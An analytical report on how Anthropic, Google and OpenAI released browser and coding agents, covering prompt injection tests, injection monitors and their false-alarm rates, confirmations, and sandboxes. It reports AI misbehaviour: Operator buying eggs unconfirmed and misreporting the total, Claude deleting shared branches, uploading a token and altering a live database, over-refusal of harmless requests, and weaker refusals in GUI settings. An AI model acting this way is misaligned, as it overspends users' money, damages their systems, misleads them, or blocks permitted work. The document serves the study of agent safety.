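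Anthropic had classifiers, monitoring and outside testing, so the charge that it had no proper safeguards is too strong if taken literally. The charge is more convincing on prompt injection, because developers had to set up the main defences themselves. OpenAI launched Operator with refusals, confirmations and active monitoring built in, but Operator was for consumers, who could not be expected to configure a virtual machine, while Anthropic's beta was for programmers. A closer comparison is the computer-use tool that OpenAI offered developers in March 2025. OpenAI warned about prompt injection in the documentation, and Willison thought developers might again have to run the sandboxed environment themselves. If he was right, OpenAI gave its developers much the same responsibility as Anthropic had.

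Critics without a rival product raised similar worries. Sherwood News wrote that Anthropic was defending a release made before it fully understood how people might misuse the tool. In his blog entry *6th January 2025*, Willison (2025) repeated what he had told the Washington Post, that language models are "inherently gullible" and that he did not see how companies could give such agents to ordinary people without enormous problems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, advised readers to be very careful about what they let Claude access, especially if they did not plan to watch it in real time. He suspected that even Anthropic's safety-minded staff did not expect users to watch that closely.

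### Whether the argument requires a public release

Anthropic's premises support starting work on computer use while models are weak, but they do not by themselves show that a public release is necessary. A company could give an ASL-2 model this ability, test attacks on it internally for a year, and still encounter the problems before the stakes rose.

Anthropic's staff identified prompt injection, the central problem, as a concern in internal testing before the launch, as OpenAI's testers had with plugins in 2023. The red team had also listed the main ways computer use could be abused, so no public beta was needed to learn that these dangers existed.

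A company can learn from releasing an agent how people behave with it. Outside developers connect the agent to software its makers never considered, attackers choose their own targets, and users respond to safeguards in ways that staff may not foresee. One such safeguard is keeping a human in the loop. In *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. Shavit and colleagues had predicted such inattention without a product to study, while Anthropic took its approval rate from records of real use.

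As a middle course, Anthropic could have limited computer use for longer to a small group like the six named companies already trying it. It would still have seen many ordinary errors, and fewer people would have been exposed to them. But it would probably have heard less from independent researchers such as Rehberger, who could test the system because it was open to developers generally. There is therefore a real safety case for a public beta, but it depends on how much outsiders find that invited testers would miss, and Anthropic offered no estimate of this.

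Anthropic said in its announcement that it was releasing computer use early to get feedback from developers, which it expected to make the feature more useful as well as safer. Both aims supported an early launch, so the launch itself doesn't show which mattered more to Anthropic.

### Whether lessons from a weak model carry over

The fourth premise adds little to the case unless what Anthropic learned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would still hold for a more dangerous model. Some lessons plausibly would, because they concern the systems around the model. A virtual machine limits which files an agent can reach, and storing passwords where the agent cannot read them limits its access to them, however intelligent the agent is.

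Anthropic's later products contain many such measures. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes an agent that runs in a virtual machine supplied by Anthropic and asks for approval before payments, deletions and potentially sensitive messages. A check outside the model compares each action with what the user intended. In October 2024, developers had to set up the virtual machine and approvals themselves. The change is consistent with Anthropic's prediction that it would learn from early use, although the company might have reached the same design through internal work.

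Lessons about the model's behaviour are less reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly failed by clicking in the wrong place or losing track of the task, and these errors become less common as models improve. The argument for early release relies on the model's weakness to keep the release safe, but a model that rarely completes a long task also reveals little about what a capable one might do with hours of unsupervised access.

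In February 2026, more than a year after the launch, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6, when working through a visual interface, sometimes assisted with misuse that it refused, or assisted with much less often, in conversation. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* quotes the company's conclusion that its standard alignment training is "likely less effective in GUI settings", meaning when the model works through windows and buttons. The previous model, Opus 4.5, gave similar results. Anthropic called these pilot tests, so the rates are uncertain. The gap may have appeared only as models grew more capable, or it may have existed from the start without anyone looking for it. In either case, the early beta had not led Anthropic to close it.

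Anthropic also had little time to apply what it learned, because it released its first model under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, seven months after the beta began.

### Whether the release pushed rivals to follow

In its argument, Anthropic compared releasing computer use sooner with releasing it later, but did not address how other developers might respond. If the launch led them to hurry, powerful models would gain the ability sooner, and Anthropic would have less time to learn than it hoped. The company had recognised this kind of risk in 2023, when it wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

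Rivals were already working on similar systems. *Claude Controls Computers* describes several companies "racing" to build models that could operate desktop applications, and mentions that in July 2024 Amazon hired leaders and staff from Adept, a start-up in this field. By 14 November, about three weeks after Anthropic's launch, The Decoder was relaying reports that Google planned to release a browser agent in December and OpenAI planned to release Operator in January. Three weeks is too short to build such a product, so both projects almost certainly began before the launch.

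Anthropic's launch could still have affected how soon other companies released their agents. Landymore opened his article by describing OpenAI's competitors as "zooming ahead", and that kind of coverage makes it harder for a company to wait. In January 2025, Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* listed Anthropic's beta first, followed by announcements from Google and Perplexity and then Operator. This order could reflect pressure from Anthropic, or several companies could have reached the same point at about the same time. OpenAI reportedly held Operator back over prompt injection while a competitor's agent was already available to developers, which is some evidence against a simple race.

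## Google's limited test and OpenAI's delayed Operator, December 2024 to April 2025

Google and OpenAI gave their first browser agents to fewer people than Anthropic had given computer use. Google let only selected testers try Project Mariner. OpenAI at first sold access to Operator only to American subscribers of its most expensive plan. OpenAI also published test results for most of Operator's safeguards, including an attack success rate for prompt injection, which neither Anthropic nor Google had done.

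### Project Mariner

Google DeepMind's chief executive announced Mariner in December 2024, seven weeks after Anthropic's launch, and called it an early research prototype (Hassabis, 2024, *Introducing Gemini 2.0*). It ran as an experimental extension to Google's Chrome browser and read both a page's image and its underlying elements, such as text, code and forms. It completed 83.5% of the tasks in WebVoyager, a test of errands on live websites, but Hassabis acknowledged that it was slow and not always accurate. A month later OpenAI reported 87% for its own model on WebVoyager, but said most of the test's tasks are relatively simple.

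Google allowed Mariner to type, scroll and click only in the user's active browser tab, and required it to ask for final confirmation before sensitive actions such as purchases. The tab limit kept Mariner's work visible to the user but did less to restrict what Mariner could access, because the extension ran in the user's own browser.

Hassabis attributed the small trial to the many open questions agents raised about safety and security. He wrote that Google was taking "an exploratory and gradual approach" that involved several prototypes, trusted testers and outside experts. An internal review group, the Responsibility and Safety Committee, helped to identify risks. Google wanted to learn from the testers before adding such abilities to more widely available products. Hassabis also wrote that Google was still working on protection against prompt injection, by trying to make the model prioritize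 the user's instructions over any it found in emails, documents or websites.

He gave no attack success rate or error rate, and the AI Agent Index found no formal public documentation of how Google intended Mariner to behave. Outsiders therefore had little evidence about Mariner's safety, although few people were exposed to it. Google was also more cautious with the agent than with the underlying model. On the day of the announcement, any developer could use an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash and try to build a browser agent with it, since the model could call functions the developer had written.

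Google later opened Mariner to American subscribers of its AI Ultra plan, which cost nearly $250 a month (VentureBeat, 2025). According to 9to5Google, this version still needed explicit confirmation to buy things, but it could work on up to ten tasks at once, which users followed through a dashboard with a live preview. Users can't watch ten tasks as closely as a single tab, so oversight depended much more on the confirmations.

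### The reported delay

The Information reported that worries about prompt injection had delayed Operator, and The Decoder relayed the report on 7 January 2025. In one example from the report, retold by Landymore, a user asks an agent to find and buy something online, and the agent lands on a malicious site with instructions to open the user's email and steal credit card details. An OpenAI employee told The Information that agents were more exposed than chatbots because they encounter more hostile material as they browse and can do more damage once an attacker controls them.

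OpenAI's safety concern is better documented than the delay. OpenAI met the January date that Bloomberg had reported in November 2024, so any postponement came before mid-November or lasted only a few weeks. OpenAI's launch documents do not mention one. The developer version arrived in March, later than Bloomberg's sources expected. OpenAI might have waited because, without protections, the model followed hostile instructions in 62% of the company's test scenarios.

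### Release to a small, paying group

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced the research preview on 23 January for American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. "To ensure a safe and iterative rollout, we are starting small," the company wrote. It had worked with DoorDash, Instacart, OpenTable, Uber and other companies whose services people might want Operator to use for them.

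Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers, so it started without the user's files or saved logins, and OpenAI could run its own checks on each screen. When a site asked for a password or payment details, Operator was supposed to hand over control so the user could type them in. OpenAI called this takeover mode and said it did not record what the user entered.

This arrangement made Operator slow to use. When Platformer's columnist asked it to buy groceries, it first searched for milk in Des Moines, Iowa, although he lived in San Francisco. He needed 15 minutes to get bananas, seltzer and raspberries into a basket, and five to check the price of a ride to the airport, mostly spent logging in. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* observed that every task in OpenAI's demonstration was already easy to do by hand, and that supervising the agent used up much of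 the time it saved.

The inconvenience gave users some protection, since an agent that has not logged in to a shop usually cannot spend the user's money there. Once the user logs in, the agent can use whatever the account allows, including a saved credit card, and safety then depends on the other safeguards.

### Refusals and blocked sites

Operator's first safeguard against harmful requests is the model's training to refuse them. OpenAI tested this on an internal set of scenarios in which the harmful request came either at the start of a conversation or midway through. Operator refused 97% of requests for illicit activities, 97% of requests for prohibited financial activities, such as buying regulated goods, and all requests for other people's sensitive data. In one example from the system card, a user asks for regulated chemicals to be delivered to a home address, and Operator declines.

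OpenAI deliberately made Operator err on the side of refusing. As a result, it handled only 55% of the harmless requests on the company's standard conversation test without refusing, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, its underlying model. On a harder set of harmful requests, Operator gave safe responses to 92% overall, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, though it did worse in one category, sexual exploitation.

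Operator also had to refuse some legal tasks, including bank transfers, share trades and decisions about job applications, because a mistake could do too much harm. It refused 94% of such tasks in OpenAI's test. OpenAI generated the test tasks synthetically and did not publish how many there were, so the figure is weaker evidence of how often Operator would refuse such requests from real users.

If the model accepted a request it should have refused, Operator still could not open websites on a blocklist. OpenAI said the list covered many gambling sites, adult sites, and drug and gun retailers. A blocklist does not depend on the model's judgement, so a persuasive prompt cannot bypass it, but it covers only the sites that someone has identified and added. OpenAI also used automated checkers that reviewed conversations as they happened and could warn or block users. It published no test results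 for the blocklist or the checkers.

### Confirmations

Most requests to a shopping agent are harmless and permitted, so the main danger is that the agent makes a mistake. To measure how often this happened, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could reverse eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, and in two of these the model removed labels from emails in bulk.

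With a sample of only 100 tasks, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, if the tasks were typical. Even 2% would be a lot for someone who used the agent every day.

OpenAI's main answer was to train the model to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as sending an email, deleting messages or placing an order. In a test of 607 tasks across 20 categories of risky action, the model asked in 92% of the cases that needed confirmation, on average. It could have asked much less often in some categories. OpenAI did not report how often the model asked unnecessarily, which matters because users tire of needless questions.

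OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That is close to the rate at which the model asked for confirmation, so the estimate holds only if users catch nearly every mistake when asked. Suppose the model makes five serious errors per 100 tasks and asks for confirmation before 92% of them. A user who catches every error when asked would be left with 0.4 per 100 tasks, while a user who catches half would be left with 2.7, a reduction of only 46%.

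Confirmation also fails when the model skips it. In a column reprinted by the NZ Herald, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler described asking Operator in February 2025 to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had logged in to several grocery services, forgetting that they had his credit cards on file. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to see the final price, but it moved on to Instacart. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his card's app notified him of a purchase.

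Operator had chosen eggs at $13.19 and paid another $18.24 in delivery, service and bag fees, a priority charge and a tip. It reported the total as $19.68, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* gives the actual total as $31.43. The entry classifies the cause of the incident as a lack of capability or robustness. OpenAI acknowledged to Fowler that Operator "occasionally" failed to send confirmations, and promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

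One purchase cannot establish how often this happened, but some failures of this kind are expected with a 92% recall rate. The wrong total also suggests that an agent may misread a price and then repeat the error when it asks the user to approve the purchase. In another of Fowler's tests, Operator missed a minus sign and told him that an internet plan cost $13 a month, when the page offered $13 off his current bill. The user therefore has to check the page as well as the agent's summary.

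### Watch mode

OpenAI added watch mode for email, financial services and other sensitive sites. It paused Operator when the user became inactive or left the page. The software enforced the pause, so it did not depend on the model recognising that an action was risky. Operator kept shopping on Instacart after Fowler had left his desk, so watch mode evidently did not cover every site where the agent could spend money.

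Watch mode can detect whether a user is active more easily than whether they are paying attention. Someone who keeps the page open while half-listening to a meeting satisfies the rule but may miss a wrong click. Having to watch also removes much of the reason for using an agent on the sites where people have the most tedious work to hand over. OpenAI reported no trial measuring how many mistakes users caught in watch mode.

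### Prompt injection and the monitor

OpenAI defended Operator against hostile pages by training the model to resist them and by having a separate model monitor the screen. To test the training, OpenAI assembled 31 prompt injection scenarios that a script could check. Older versions of the model had been vulnerable to each kind of scenario.

| Version of the model | Scenarios in which it followed the injection |
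|---|---|
| No mitigations | 62% |
| Warnings in the prompt only | 47% |
| Final model | 23% |

The final figure is equivalent to about seven of the 31 scenarios and does not estimate how likely an attack on the open web is to succeed. OpenAI had picked situations that were hard for its models, which would make the figure too high for crude attacks, but an attacker who studied the finished product could devise new attacks. The company cautioned that not every successful injection in the set was an actual concern. Its staff reviewed the results by hand and judged that one truly concerning example remained, which the monitor caught.

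In its announcement of the underlying model, OpenAI wrote that the model had recognised "all but one case" from an early internal session of attack testing. The announcement omitted the 23% figure, which appeared in the system card. Both statements may be true, since they describe different tests, but someone who read only the announcement would have got too favourable an impression.

The monitor examined the screen and paused the task if it detected a possible injection. The user could then keep the task paused or let it continue. OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 injection attempts from its attack sessions and reported 99% recall, with one attempt missed. The company called that case borderline and said the injection had not worked on Operator. Precision, the share of alarms that were real, was 90%. On 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, the monitor raised 46 false alarms, or about one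 in 298.

Even with these strong results, most of the monitor's alarms would be false if attacks were rare. If one screen in 10,000 carried an attack, a million screens would include 100 attacks, and the monitor would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 3,356 false alarms on the 999,900 harmless screens, so only 99 of about 3,455 alarms, or roughly 3%, would be real.

In general, if attacks appear on a share *p* of screens, the monitor catches a share *r* of them and it wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless screens, then

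precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With *r* = 0.99 and *f* = 46/13,704, precision changes with the frequency of attacks as follows.

| Screens that carry an attack | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 75% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% |

OpenAI's 90% precision figure comes from a test in which attacks were far more common than anyone would expect on the web. If the monitor correctly flagged 76 attempts with 90% precision, it raised only about eight false alarms in that test. Including the 46 false alarms from normal screens would lower precision to 62% or less, so OpenAI must have left them out. At the false alarm rate OpenAI measured in normal use, about one screen in 34 would have to contain an attack for 90% of alarms to be real.

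Nobody has published how often Operator's users encountered a prompt injection, so the figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption. The true rate is probably low, in which case most alarms will interrupt people who are in no danger. If each screen carried the same independent risk of a false alarm, a 50-screen task would have about a 16% chance of at least one. Users who have dismissed a dozen false alarms may well dismiss a real one too.

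The monitor can be a good safeguard even if most of its alarms are false. A false alarm delays the user by a few seconds, while a successful attack might take away control of their email account, so it makes sense to accept many false alarms to prevent one attack. However, the monitor leaves the final decision to the user, who will mostly have seen false alarms and may therefore dismiss a real one.

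The 99% recall figure also calls for some caution. OpenAI said it raised recall from 79% to 99% in one day after new discoveries in one attack session. This is good evidence that it could respond quickly to a known attack, but it also shows that a monitor could miss about a fifth of the attempts before OpenAI adjusted it to them. OpenAI does not specify in the system card whether it kept the 77 test attempts separate from those it used to make that adjustment. If the two sets overlapped, recall on unfamiliar attacks could be well below 99%.

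OpenAI did not claim to have solved prompt injection, pointing out that many of its safeguards were themselves machine learning models, which attackers can also deceive. By December 2025 it was saying that the problem might never be fully solved, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

### Review after the fact

Once a task had passed all these barriers, automated systems and human reviewers could still find misuse in the records. OpenAI said they would look for prohibited activity in priority areas such as child safety and deception, and for patterns that might indicate a new kind of attack. OpenAI could add such a pattern to the monitor within hours and warn or ban users who broke its rules.

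Review is central to a policy of learning from release because it can protect later users, but it cannot recall an email or return a payment. OpenAI published no figures on how much misuse the reviewers found or how quickly they found it, so outsiders could not tell how well the review worked.

### Low ratings from a model that misread the screen

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could deploy only models that it rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, and Operator met that requirement. OpenAI reused GPT-4o's ratings for persuasion and cybersecurity. It ran new tests where it thought computer use might matter, checking whether Operator could operate biological research tools and whether it could acquire resources and run copies of AI models.

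Operator passed only 1% of the biology tasks. It found the right page for a genetic sequence in all ten attempts but never copied the opening letters correctly, because it misread them or miscounted. In the autonomy tests, it reached the last step of renting a powerful processor online in 60% of attempts, and in 80% with more detailed prompts. But it created a digital wallet in only 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o working without a screen. When it needed a long password or key, it almost always read the characters from the screenshot instead of copying and pasting them, and got them wrong.

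The Low ratings were accurate for the product OpenAI was releasing, but they depended heavily on the model's poor reading of random-looking text, a limitation that better vision or command-line access would remove. Anthropic's assessment of computer use had depended on a similar weakness.

### What "starting small" meant in practice

OpenAI gave the limits of its testing as the reason for the small release. It had recruited outside testers in twenty countries, who together spoke two dozen languages, and asked them to try to get around Operator's safeguards. Because the agent was connected to the live internet, OpenAI advised them to avoid tasks that could do real harm, and some built mock websites, databases and emails to demonstrate attacks safely. The company acknowledged that their findings might not capture the worst real-world risks. It said it would therefore begin with a limited group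 whose use it could monitor closely, then strengthen the safeguards before a broader release.

This is a better argument for a public trial than a general appeal to feedback, because it rests on something the earlier tests could not show. It is also a reason to keep the trial small, since users would be exposed to whatever the testers had missed. But OpenAI did not publish the number of users, and it selected them by their willingness to pay $200 a month, whereas Google had picked its testers. A high price limits the number of users and brings in revenue, but it does not ensure that they understand the risks.

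OpenAI planned to extend Operator to its cheaper Plus plan and to business customers once it was "confident in its safety and usability at scale". It set no error rate or attack success rate for reaching that point, so the policy has to be judged by what OpenAI did over the next months.

OpenAI first expanded access to Operator by country. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025) reports that Operator had reached the United Kingdom, India, Japan, Brazil and several other countries by 21 February, and the European Union, Switzerland and Norway by 13 March. It remained experimental and limited to the $200 plan in every country. Expanding access in this way fits the policy OpenAI had announced.

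The release to developers fits less well. On 11 March, less than seven weeks after Operator's launch, OpenAI's *New tools for building agents* (2025) introduced what the company called its first set of building blocks for agents, including API access to Operator's model. This too was a limited preview, open at first only to selected developers. But those developers could run the model outside OpenAI's browser and let it operate a whole computer, where, as the company acknowledged, it was less reliable and a successful prompt injection could do more damage.

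In an addition to the system card, OpenAI listed other ways the API raised the risk. Developers could rewrite the model's standing instructions, making it easier to get around refusals, and could automate spam or fraud on a larger scale. The company carried over its checks for prompt injections and sensitive sites, supplied a ready-made container for isolating the agent, and expanded its monitoring for misuse. It recommended human oversight when the agent was used outside the browser. New attack tests showed that the safeguards helped, but that mistakes and misuse by developers remained possible.

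OpenAI had announced in January that the API version would come soon. When it released that version, it cited the new attack tests to justify the safeguards. It did not mention anything it had learned from Operator's users, though it may have learned a good deal from them that it did not publish.

On 23 May OpenAI replaced Operator's model with one built on o3, a newer model trained to reason at greater length, but kept the older version in the API. OpenAI (2025) repeated several of its January tests in an addendum to o3's system card, and VentureBeat reported the scores on general ability.

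| Test | January model | May model |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation when needed | 92% | 94% |
| Refused illicit activities | 97% | 100% |
| Refused harmless requests | 30% | 13% |
| Followed the injection | 23% | 20% |
| Completed OSWorld tasks | 38.1% | 42.9% |

The clearest improvement was in needless refusals, which fell by more than half while refusals of harmful tasks rose. Resistance to injection changed by about one scenario out of 31, which could easily be due to chance. OpenAI called the monitor the primary layer of defence against injections and said that it was unchanged from the previous Operator. That may mean the version in use just before the switch, so there could have been smaller updates since January. Still, OpenAI reported no measured improvement in the monitor after four months of public use, although concern about injections had reportedly delayed the launch.

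The best evidence that OpenAI learned from the trial is that its new model asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test set, three months after the company had promised Fowler stricter rules for purchases. OpenAI did not attribute this result to his complaint about the eggs or to any other user's complaint, and it did not publish the number of transactions in the set or the older model's score on them. Still, the timing and subject of the result match the promise.

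Another comparison in the addendum looks doubtful. It lists scores of 0.37 for the January Operator and 0.97 for the new one on StrongREJECT, which tests resistance to known tricks for getting around refusals. In January, OpenAI reported 0.66 for Operator and 0.37 for GPT-4o. The addendum labels the measure differently, so OpenAI may have scored the old model again, but it may also have copied GPT-4o's result by mistake. If it was a mistake, the real improvement would be about half as large as it appears.

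OpenAI never offered Operator on the Plus plan under that name. According to the *ChatGPT agent* (2025) release notes, the company released Operator's successor to Pro, Plus and Team subscribers together on 17 July, and the new agent could also draw on connected email and document accounts. OpenAI had kept Operator to a small group for almost six months, as promised, but the larger audience then received a more capable agent than the one that group had tried.

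## Coding agents in 2025 and the move from permission prompts to sandboxes

While OpenAI limited Operator to its $200 plan, it and its rivals released coding agents to many more people. Six such agents launched between February and June 2025. Their developers wrote far less about why release was safe than Anthropic had written about computer use. Over the following year, they changed how often the agents had to ask permission.

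### Six launches and the reasons for them

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 as a limited research preview, alongside the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Code runs in a terminal, a text window where programmers type commands. It can search a project, edit files, run tests and send code to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic said it wanted to "better understand how developers use Claude for coding to inform future model improvements". Four months earlier, it had defended releasing computer use as a way to address safety problems while models were weak. It gave no safety reason for releasing Claude Code, and the safety remarks in the announcement were about the new model.

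OpenAI followed on 16 April with Codex CLI (command-line interface), which also runs in the terminal. Fortune (2025) called it the company's first significant open-source tool since 2019 and described the day's releases as an attempt to get ahead of rivals. OpenAI's *This week's launches*, a note to developers, described only the tool's usefulness in turning plain language into working code.

A month later OpenAI launched a second product, called simply Codex, which works on the company's servers. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Codex* (2025) that it was releasing a research preview "in line with our iterative deployment strategy". None of the other five announcements tied the release to a safety policy. OpenAI did not say what it hoped to learn from users, but it explained how they could check the agent's work and warned that they still had to review all of the code before using it.

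Abdullahi (2025) reported in *GitHub Copilot's New AI Coding Agent Saves Developers Time* that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced its Copilot coding agent at Microsoft's Build conference in May. GitHub wanted programmers to hand time-consuming, boring tasks to the agent. It described the agent's safeguards at length, mainly to reassure customers that their existing security rules would still apply. It did not argue that releasing the agent would make AI safer.

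Google opened its agent Jules to the public on 20 May 2025, after an early version in December 2024. Anyone could use it without joining a waiting list, wherever Google's Gemini model was available. In *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*, Korevec (2025) wrote that software development with agents was moving "from prototype to product". On privacy, she promised that Google would not train on users' private code, but she gave no safety reason for the release. Jules left beta on 6 August (Willison, 2025).

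Google released its terminal agent, Gemini CLI, on 25 June. In *Gemini CLI*, Mullen and Salva (2025) justified the launch by citing programmers' demand for AI help in the terminal, and offered 1,000 free requests a day. They gave no safety reason either. On security, they said only that the code was open, so developers could inspect it and help improve it. In a newsletter that month, Google (2025) added that the tool kept a human in the loop for oversight.

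| Agent | Launch | Where it works | Who could use it at launch | Safety reason for releasing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | February 2025 | User's machine | Limited research preview | None |
| Codex CLI | April 2025 | User's machine | Anyone with an OpenAI key | None |
| Codex | May 2025 | OpenAI's servers | Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers | Iterative deployment |
| Copilot coding agent | May 2025 | GitHub's servers | Copilot Enterprise and Pro+ customers | None |
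| Jules | May 2025 | Google's servers | Everyone in Gemini's regions | None |
| Gemini CLI | June 2025 | User's machine | Anyone with a Google account | None |

The last column shows how developers justified these launches, but not how carefully they prepared them, since a company can test a product thoroughly and still leave safety out of the announcement. Even so, Google released its coding agents on very different terms from its browser agent. It restricted Mariner to chosen testers and then to paying subscribers, but offered Jules and Gemini CLI for free. A terminal agent can run any command its user can, which is more power than Mariner had in a browser tab.

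Programmers are better prepared than shoppers to use agents, since they can read what the agent writes and usually undo its edits. They were also willing to pay. Willison had expected terminal agents to remain niche, and was surprised to hear from so many people who spent hundreds of dollars a month on Claude Code.

### One failing test, two designs

The six agents follow two basic designs, and a small repair shows the difference. Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more. A test, which is a short program that checks whether the shop's code gives the right answer, has begun to fail for an order of exactly $50. The code probably checks for "more than 50" instead of "at least 50".

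In the design Anthropic chose for Claude Code, the agent works on the programmer's own machine and asks before it changes or runs anything:

1. The programmer opens a terminal in the project's folder and asks the agent to fix the test.
2. The agent reads the test and the delivery code. Reading changes nothing, so it needs no permission.
3. It asks to run the test and see the error, and the programmer approves.
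4. It shows the one-line correction it wants to make, and the programmer approves.
5. It asks to run all the project's tests, in case the correction broke something else, and the programmer approves.
6. The tests pass, and it asks permission to record the change in the project's history.

A one-line repair has taken four approvals. Each lets the programmer stop a mistake. For example, if the agent wrongly decided that old data was causing the failure, it would have to ask before wiping the database. But the prompt is the only barrier. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an approved command can write anywhere the user's account can. Approving a script without reading it therefore permits everything the script does.

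Cloud Codex asks nothing along the way, because the agent works on a copy:

1. The programmer types the request into ChatGPT.
2. OpenAI's service creates a container, copies the project into it and installs the other software the project needs, following a script the programmer has supplied.
3. The agent starts work with no internet access, which OpenAI also set out in the accompanying addendum to its system card.
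4. The agent reads, edits and runs tests as often as it needs to, usually for between one and 30 minutes.
5. It records the change inside the container and attaches terminal logs and test results as evidence.
6. The programmer reads the change and then asks for revisions, copies it to their own machine or opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge it into the shared project.

In the sandbox, an agent that wiped the database would destroy only a copy. If someone had planted hostile instructions in the project, the agent might follow them, but it could not send the code to an outside website. The programmer approves or rejects the finished change once, instead of deciding on four parts of it separately.

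An agent could make the test pass by editing it to expect the wrong delivery charge, and the container would not prevent this. Bad code also becomes dangerous once someone runs it outside the container. GitHub added safeguards for this stage. Its agent can save work only to branches (separate lines of development) that it created. Where a project requires a review, the person who assigned the task cannot approve the result. Automated build and release steps also wait for human approval. Unlike OpenAI at launch, GitHub let its agent go online while it worked, but only to a list of trusted sites that customers could change.

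### Approval fatigue

Operator had asked for confirmation only before actions with outside effects, but Claude Code asked before nearly every command, and the number of prompts turned out to be a weakness. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the share of requests that users approved rose from about 93% in early 2026 to 97% by August. The company took this as a sign that many users were approving requests without reading them.

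Most of the commands are safe and a careful user would approve them too, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Other figures make Anthropic's reading more convincing. Users rejected 39% of plans when Claude presented a whole plan for approval, so they were willing to refuse when a question seemed worth considering. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

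Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

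The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so programmers protecting their own files would probably do better. Anthropic published the results to explain why a classifier should replace the prompts, so it also had a product to promote. Even so, a safeguard that people use well only when they are not tired is poorly suited to agents that run for hours.

The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic reported that the testers blocked six of the commands the classifier allowed, so adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. That they caught so few suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

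### Fewer prompts and firmer boundaries

Developers offered ways to skip the prompts from early on. Codex CLI had a "full auto" mode in which the agent worked without approvals, and OpenAI described it as safe because the agent ran in a sandbox with no network. A later version had a setting that removed both the approvals and the sandbox. OpenAI put the word "danger" in the setting's name and advised against using it outside an isolated environment. Claude Code had an equivalent setting, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* gave much the same warning. Both companies left the decision to users, and Anthropic's figures suggest that many accepted the risk.

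OpenAI loosened cloud Codex's restrictions on 3 June 2025, 18 days after launch, by letting users give the agent internet access while it worked. On the same day it opened Codex to subscribers of the cheaper Plus plan. Internet access lets an agent read documentation or download a missing component. It also removes the protection that made the original design strong, because a hostile page can reach the agent and a hijacked agent can send data out. OpenAI's launch announcement had listed the lack of internet access under "secure execution". A short update added to that announcement referred readers to the documentation and gave no reason for the change. Users had to turn internet access on, so anyone who left it off kept the original protection.

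Anthropic moved towards isolation that October. In Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the company named approval fatigue as a danger and introduced a sandbox for commands that Claude Code runs on the user's machine. The operating system enforces two limits:

- *Files.* Commands can change files in the project's folder but not outside it.
- *Network.* Commands can reach the internet only through a separate program that checks each address against an approved list and asks the user about new ones.

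Anthropic argued that a sandbox must limit both file and network access. An agent with unrestricted network access could leak the keys a programmer uses to log in to other machines. An agent that could change any file could alter the system, escape the sandbox and get online. In the delivery example, Claude could run the tests and correct the code without asking, and the programmer would see a prompt only if a command tried to reach something outside the limits.

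In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. The company did not report how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped, so the figure measures convenience better than safety. Fewer prompts could still improve safety if users paid more attention to those that remained, an argument OpenAI also makes in its Codex documentation. Codex applies its sandbox automatically under the default permissions, whereas Claude Code users had to turn theirs on.

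The agent asks for permission less often, but the operating system now enforces limits that previously depended on the user's attention. Anthropic overstated the result when it claimed that the sandbox fully isolates even a successful prompt injection. A hijacked agent could still damage files in the project's folder, misuse any site on the approved list, or write harmful code that the programmer later runs outside the sandbox.

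On the same day, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that, like Codex and Jules, runs on its developer's servers. The programmer's passwords and signing keys stay outside the sandbox. When Claude tries to send code to GitHub, a separate service checks where the code is going and attaches the real credentials only if the destination is allowed.

### Accidents that a sandbox does not stop

A sandbox is of little use when the task requires access to something valuable. Engineers use coding agents to manage shared servers and live databases, and an agent sealed off from those systems cannot do the work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal record of agent misbehaviour. Claude had deleted branches from a shared project after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and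 tried to change the structure of a live database.

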